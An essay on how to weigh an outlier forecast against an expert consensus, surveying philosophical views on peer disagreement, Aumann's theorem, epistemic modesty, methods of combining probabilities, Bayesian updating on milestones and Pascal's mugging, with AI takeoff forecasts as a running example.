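The length and detail of Hanson's book don't make its premise more likely. His account of em cities, wages and families starts by assuming that ems exist, and he could have written it equally well in a world where emulation was 50 years away or impossible. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes Hanson's estimate that the analysis would be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold. If a reader gives those assumptions a 5% chance, there is a 5% chance that the book will be useful in that way, and more detail wouldn't raise that chance.

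## How to decide what probability to give an outlier forecast

A reader who has checked a forecast's wording, its author's record and its argument still has to choose a probability. Suppose the median forecast from an expert panel gives an event a 5% chance, a well-informed outlier gives it 60%, and the reader finds the outlier's argument fairly convincing. The probability the reader should choose depends partly on how far one person's opinion should move another's, which philosophers have disputed for more than twenty years.

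### Giving a peer equal weight

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the "equal weight view" that you should give an epistemic peer's opinion as much weight as your own. Elga defines a peer as someone you would expect to be right as often as you when the two of you disagree.

Elga imagines two friends who are equally good at judging horse races and disagree about which horse won. If each could reasonably be 70% confident of being right, then after 100 such disagreements each should expect to have been right about 70 times, and so conclude, without checking any results, that they are the better judge. That is absurd, so each should be only 50% confident.

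The circumstances of a disagreement can change this. If you expected beforehand that your friend would be the one at fault in 80% of hot-day disagreements, because they think badly in hot weather, you can be 80% confident that you're right when you disagree on a hot day. Similarly, if two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one gets $28 each and the other $280, the first needn't move halfway toward $280, because before doing the sum they would have expected an answer that looked ridiculous to be wrong.

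The philosopher David Christensen holds a similar view. In a talk described in The Swarthmore Phoenix's *Philosopher Urges Epistemological Conciliation* (2007), he said that people should explain a disagreement without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed question. Under this rule, a believer in fast takeoff could explain a disagreement with economists by showing that they answered the survey in five minutes, but not by saying that they don't see that AI will improve itself. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, argues that some of this rule's difficulties also arise for philosophers who ask for less deference.

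Taken literally, the equal weight view seems to require people to give up almost every controversial opinion. Elga replies that people who disagree deeply are seldom peers in his sense. His example is two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she thinks Beth is less likely than she is to be right about abortion.

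This reply also makes it easy for outlier forecasters to discount their critics. A believer in fast takeoff and a sceptical economist probably disagree about how intelligence works and how quickly companies adopt new tools, so each can decline to treat the other as a peer. Elga accepts that his view gives no definite answer in disputes this deep. It does give one when people share most of their assumptions, so forecasters should worry most about critics who agree with them on nearly everything else.

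### When the evidence justifies holding firm

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view because it ignores what the evidence supports. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, and one arrives at 80% and the other at 20%. Under equal weighting, both move to 50%. If the evidence supports 20%, the person who read it correctly has to move as far as the person who misread it. Or suppose the evidence supports 30%, but the peers misread it as 70% and 90%. Under the equal weight view, it would then be reasonable for both to believe 80%.

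Kelly would instead weigh people's opinions together with the original evidence, an approach he calls the "total evidence view". He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to colleagues, who one after another declare it unsound. The mathematician should become less confident, because even good mathematicians make mistakes they can't see. But the proof is still strong evidence, and one colleague's mistaken verdict shouldn't cancel it. As more colleagues independently reject the proof, their combined opinions count for more and eventually outweigh it.

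Kelly thinks Elga's horse-race argument doesn't count against this view, because the view doesn't require anyone to be 70% confident in every disagreement. The right level of confidence depends on the evidence in each case. But people who have misread the evidence can feel just as sure as people who have read it correctly. Kelly admits this difficulty, though he thinks people who reason well usually have at least some sign of it.

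The dispute is still open. In *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, Stewart Cohen replied to Kelly that something close to equal weighting must be correct. Weatherson (2013) pointed out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that the equal weight view undermines itself, since anyone who believes it has peers who reject it and should therefore become less confident in it. Christensen joked in an interview with 3:16 AM that he was probably a bit more confident in his view than the view itself allowed. *More Hope for Conciliationism* argues that if evidence of their own fallibility should affect people's beliefs at all, they should probably move a long way towards their peers' views.

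How a reader should judge a forecast depends largely on how well they can check the argument themselves. A reader who can follow the feedback model of AI research and find a step that the panel overlooked has some evidence of the kind Kelly describes, while one who can't follow the model has little to go on except other people's opinions. In either case, an argument about 2060 is far less conclusive than a mathematical proof, so the reader should defer to contrary opinion sooner than they would with a proof.

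### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people can't "agree to disagree" under certain conditions. They must start with the same prior, meaning the probabilities they would give before learning anything that the other doesn't know. Each must correctly update on their own information by Bayes's rule. Their current probabilities for some event must also be common knowledge, meaning that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. If these conditions hold, the two probabilities are equal.

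*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) explains the proof with an example in which John and Mary see a car speed away and estimate its age. C is the set of all situations in which it is common knowledge that John's estimate is x and Mary's is y.

- John may have different reasons in different parts of C, but his estimate is x in all of them. If he knew only that he was somewhere in C, his estimate would be an average of x's, which is x.
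- By the same reasoning, Mary's estimate would be y if she knew only that she was somewhere in C.
- In that case both would have the same prior and the same information, so their estimates would have to match. Therefore x = y.

People who reach agreement in this way can end up with a probability higher than any of their separate estimates, rather than an average of them. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each then sees a different, independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of 49 to 9. When the two people learn each other's numbers, both should move up to 84%.

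Cowen and Hanson report that other researchers have proved similar results with weaker assumptions, including for people who are only nearly certain of each other's opinions or who have limited ability to calculate. They also point out that if John is using Mary's opinion properly, Mary shouldn't be able to predict whether his next estimate will be above or below the one she has just given. In real arguments, people can usually predict this easily.

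The shared prior is the most important assumption, because people with different priors can disagree forever. Cowen and Hanson think most lasting disagreement arises because each person starts out believing they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. They call such disagreements dishonest, even if nobody lies, because people criticise others for holding flattering beliefs without evidence and then do the same themselves.

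This argument applies to the panel as much as to the outlier, so it can't show which of them is right. It is also weaker against someone with independent evidence of being a better judge, such as a long record of accurate forecasts. And people may reasonably start from different priors about an event without close precedents. For example, Hanson began with the history of economic growth and Yudkowsky with an account of how minds work, and neither choice obviously came from self-flattery.

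### Modesty and its critics

Gregory Lewis, in the essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that people should nearly always adopt an idealised expert consensus and give their own view no more weight than any one peer's. Suppose two equally good judges put the chance that a tree is an oak at 80% and 40%. A stranger who knew only those numbers would do best to say 60%, and Lewis thinks each judge should too. People who reject a consensus often point out that the experts are biased or have a poor record, but Lewis replies that they also need to show that they are better than the experts. He thinks even the best contrarians are wrong more often than not, though they are right more often than chance.

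In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that people should instead ask whether the experts gain anything by being right. An amateur is unlikely to spot a mispriced share, because thousands of professionals would profit from correcting the price, but might more easily spot a central bank's mistake, because the bank's officials may lose nothing by continuing to make it. His example was the Bank of Japan, whose policy he thought was much too tight.

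Yudkowsky also rejects the argument that people should distrust their own methods because cranks trust theirs. Dreamers often think they are awake, but someone who is awake has evidence that a dreamer lacks, so they needn't conclude that there is a one in three chance they are asleep. Likewise, a forecaster who has practised calibration shouldn't ignore that practice just because an untrained forecaster might claim to be equally reliable.

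The best reply to Lewis is that choosing the experts already takes a lot of judgement. Lewis himself gives the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether a vastly more powerful explosive was possible. Most explosives experts would have said no, but the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. This problem is especially severe for forecasts about advanced AI, because no established field studies the question.

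Deference can also make a group's estimate worse. A commenter on Lewis's essay described a simulation in which people guess a cow's weight one after another, each averaging their own observation with the crowd's guess so far. The more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. Lewis suggests that people keep two numbers, their own reading of the evidence and the number they would act on, and publish the first. If three people's own readings are 80%, 40% and 40%, the average is 53%. If the second person defers to the first and announces 60%, the average rises to 60% without any new evidence.

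Yudkowsky's critics can reply that anyone can claim to have found a broken institution. The Bayesian Investor blog's *Book Review* of *Inadequate Equilibria* says people who make this claim should have decent evidence that they are above average. Yudkowsky similarly warns in the book's chapter *Living in an Inadequate World* that a sloppy thinker will find expert failure every time they look for it. *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, another response to the book, agrees that people should judge each case separately but calls this fairly obvious. Its author hadn't come across the extreme modesty that Yudkowsky attacks.

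Lewis's default of deferring to the consensus is better, because most people who reject a consensus turn out to be wrong, but Yudkowsky better explains when to depart from it. A reader can use both by starting near the panel's forecast and giving the outlier more weight for specific reasons, such as the forecaster's good record on similar questions or signs that the panel has never studied this one.

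### Combining the two forecasts

Suppose the reader gives the outlier a weight of 0.2 and the consensus a weight of 0.8. The simplest method is to average the probabilities:

(0.8 × 5%) + (0.2 × 60%) = 16%

The other common method is to average the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert the result back into a probability. The consensus of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, or log odds of −2.94. The outlier's 60% is odds of 3 to 2, or log odds of 0.41.

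(0.8 × −2.94) + (0.2 × 0.41) ≈ −2.27

That corresponds to odds of about 0.103 to 1, or a probability of about 9%.

The methods differ because they measure the distance between forecasts differently. Suppose the consensus were one in a million instead of 5%. Averaging the probabilities would still give 12%, down from 16%, because the outlier alone contributes 12 points. Averaging the log odds would give about one in 58,000, down from 9%. If the consensus were exactly 0%, the log-odds result would also be 0%, however much weight the outlier had.

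Averaging probabilities makes sense when the reader thinks one side has the right account of the question but doesn't know which. The weight of 0.2 is then the probability that the outlier's account is right. Fast takeoff is roughly like this, because the feedback from AI research either sustains itself or dies away. Averaging log odds makes more sense when both sides are making imperfect estimates from much the same evidence, and when someone who says 0.1% means something different from someone who says 1%. Practised forecasters are more likely to make that distinction than people answering a public survey.

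Neither method is right when the forecasters have independent evidence. Both give 70% for two forecasts of 70%, but the earlier example showed that the correct answer can be 84%.

There is no formula for the starting weight. Elga's account of peers suggests asking how often, leaving aside the disputed argument, you would expect someone with this record to be right when they disagreed this much with this panel. Most readers will only be able to give a rough range, so it helps to see how much the resulting probability changes across it. The last two columns of this table show what happens after the milestone described below.

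| Outlier's starting weight | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds | Weight after the milestone | New average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | 6% | 0.21 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 9% | 0.56 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 22% | 0.83 | 51% |

### Updating after a milestone

Suppose the two sides had also forecast an earlier milestone, to which the consensus gave a 10% chance and the outlier 50%, and the milestone occurs. The reader's own probability for it was (0.8 × 10%) + (0.2 × 50%), or 18%. The outlier's account contributed 10 of those 18 points, so by Bayes's rule the outlier's new weight is

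(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 10/18 ≈ 0.56

and the new probability of the main event is

(0.44 × 5%) + (0.56 × 60%) ≈ 36%

If the milestone hadn't occurred, the weight would have fallen to 0.12 and the probability to about 12%. Before the result, the reader should have given an 18% chance to moving to 36% and an 82% chance to moving to 12%. The average, weighted by those chances, is 16%, which is where the reader started. It is a mistake to plan to raise the probability if the milestone occurs but not to lower it if it doesn't.

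This calculation assumes, above all, that neither side revises its own forecast of the main event. A surprising milestone would probably change both forecasts. If the consensus rose to 15% and the outlier to 70%, the new average would be about 46%. The calculation also assumes that one of the two accounts is right, although both could be wrong, and that the milestone tests the point they disagree on. An AI's gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, for example, was weak evidence about whether AI research can speed itself up.

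Both sides also need to have stated their forecasts before the result, and nobody should have picked the milestone afterwards because it suited the outlier. If the outlier made 20 such forecasts, the reader should update on all 20, including the failures, and allow for any causes the results share. This update works only if the reader is averaging probabilities. If the reader is averaging log odds, the weight measures how much they trust each side, not the probability that one account is right, so they can't use Bayes's rule to update it.

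### Mistakes in setting the weights

Readers shouldn't defer fully to experts who have never studied the question, as seems true of many AI researchers asked about human-level AI. But a reader who gives such a panel less weight shouldn't move all of that weight to the outlier. Suppose the panel's forecast is 5% and the outlier's is 60%, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the average is 16%. If the reader cuts the panel's weight to 0.5 and gives the other 0.3 to a rough outside view of 10%, the average rises only to 17.5%. If the outlier received that 0.3 instead, the average would be 32.5%.

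Another mistake is to give a forecaster a large weight because of one spectacular hit, despite Denrell and Fang's evidence that such hits can be a sign of poor judgement. Readers also tend to count people who copied each other as if they had reached their views independently. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who observed that nearly all the Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it, and who couldn't believe this was an accident. Kelly adds that students who believe something because their teacher does may be perfectly reliable, but their agreement provides no evidence beyond the teacher's own opinion.

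This error can be enormous. Suppose ten people all start at 50% and arrive at 70%. If each had independent evidence, the combined odds would be (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. If nine of them copied the tenth, the combined probability should still be 70%. Most real groups lie in between. Experts who herd towards a safe answer and outliers who all work from the same company's data both provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasters would.

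A reader can also easily count one argument twice, by giving the outlier more weight because its argument is good and then raising the final probability again for the same reason. The outlier's 60% already reflects the argument, so the argument's quality should affect the calculation only once, through the weight.

### Acting on a small probability

People can think an event probably won't happen and still prepare for it, as they do when they insure a house against fire. Suppose a government could spend $20 million on a plan that would prevent $250 million of damage if the event occurred. The plan is worth its cost if the chance of the event is above 20/250, or 8%. The consensus of 5% is too low to justify it, but the combined forecasts of 9% and 16% are both high enough, so the choice of averaging method doesn't affect this decision. If the plan cost $10 million, even the consensus would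 justify it, and the government wouldn't need to settle who was right.

Karnofsky made a case for acting on this kind of probability in 2021, when he estimated a more than 10% chance of world-transforming AI by 2036. He acknowledged that no firm expert consensus supported the figure, but he thought that waiting for one could take decades, and that anyone who always waited would never be among the first to notice an important problem. He also argued that taking the claim seriously was the best way to attract experts who might refute it. For these reasons, he was willing to accept some risk of fooling himself.

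That is a good argument for research and reversible precautions. It is weaker for expensive or permanent steps, because preparations for a 10% chance turn out to be unneeded nine times out of ten. Money spent on one unlikely danger also can't be spent on others, so the comparison should include them.

Multiplying probability by reward is an unreliable way to decide when the probability is tiny and the stakes have no limit, because anyone can then control your decisions by promising a large enough reward. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky described in 2007 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed, a stranger asks for your money and promises an enormous reward in return. Suppose the stranger wants $100 and promises $1 trillion tomorrow. If you see a one in a billion chance that the promise is true, the expected reward is $1,000, so handing over the $100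 seems worthwhile. If you lower the chance to one in a trillion, the stranger can promise a thousand times more, and the expected reward stays the same.

To avoid this problem, philosophers have proposed capping how much any outcome can matter, ignoring probabilities below some threshold, or lowering the probability as the promised reward grows. Each approach has drawbacks. For instance, a threshold could lead you to ignore many small risks one at a time even when together they make a disaster likely.

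People can test a 10% estimate, unlike the mugger's. Forecasters can check their calibration on events they call 10% likely, and critics can dispute particular steps in the argument. Nobody can check a one-in-a-billion estimate this way, and the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind it is far greater than one in a billion. People don't agree on how small a probability can get before multiplying it by the size of the disaster stops being trustworthy. A practical safeguard is to repeat the calculation with the probability a well-informed sceptic would give. If a plan is worthwhile only because the imagined disaster is so large, and nobody can say what evidence would raise or lower its probability, the reader is in much the same position as the mugger's victim.
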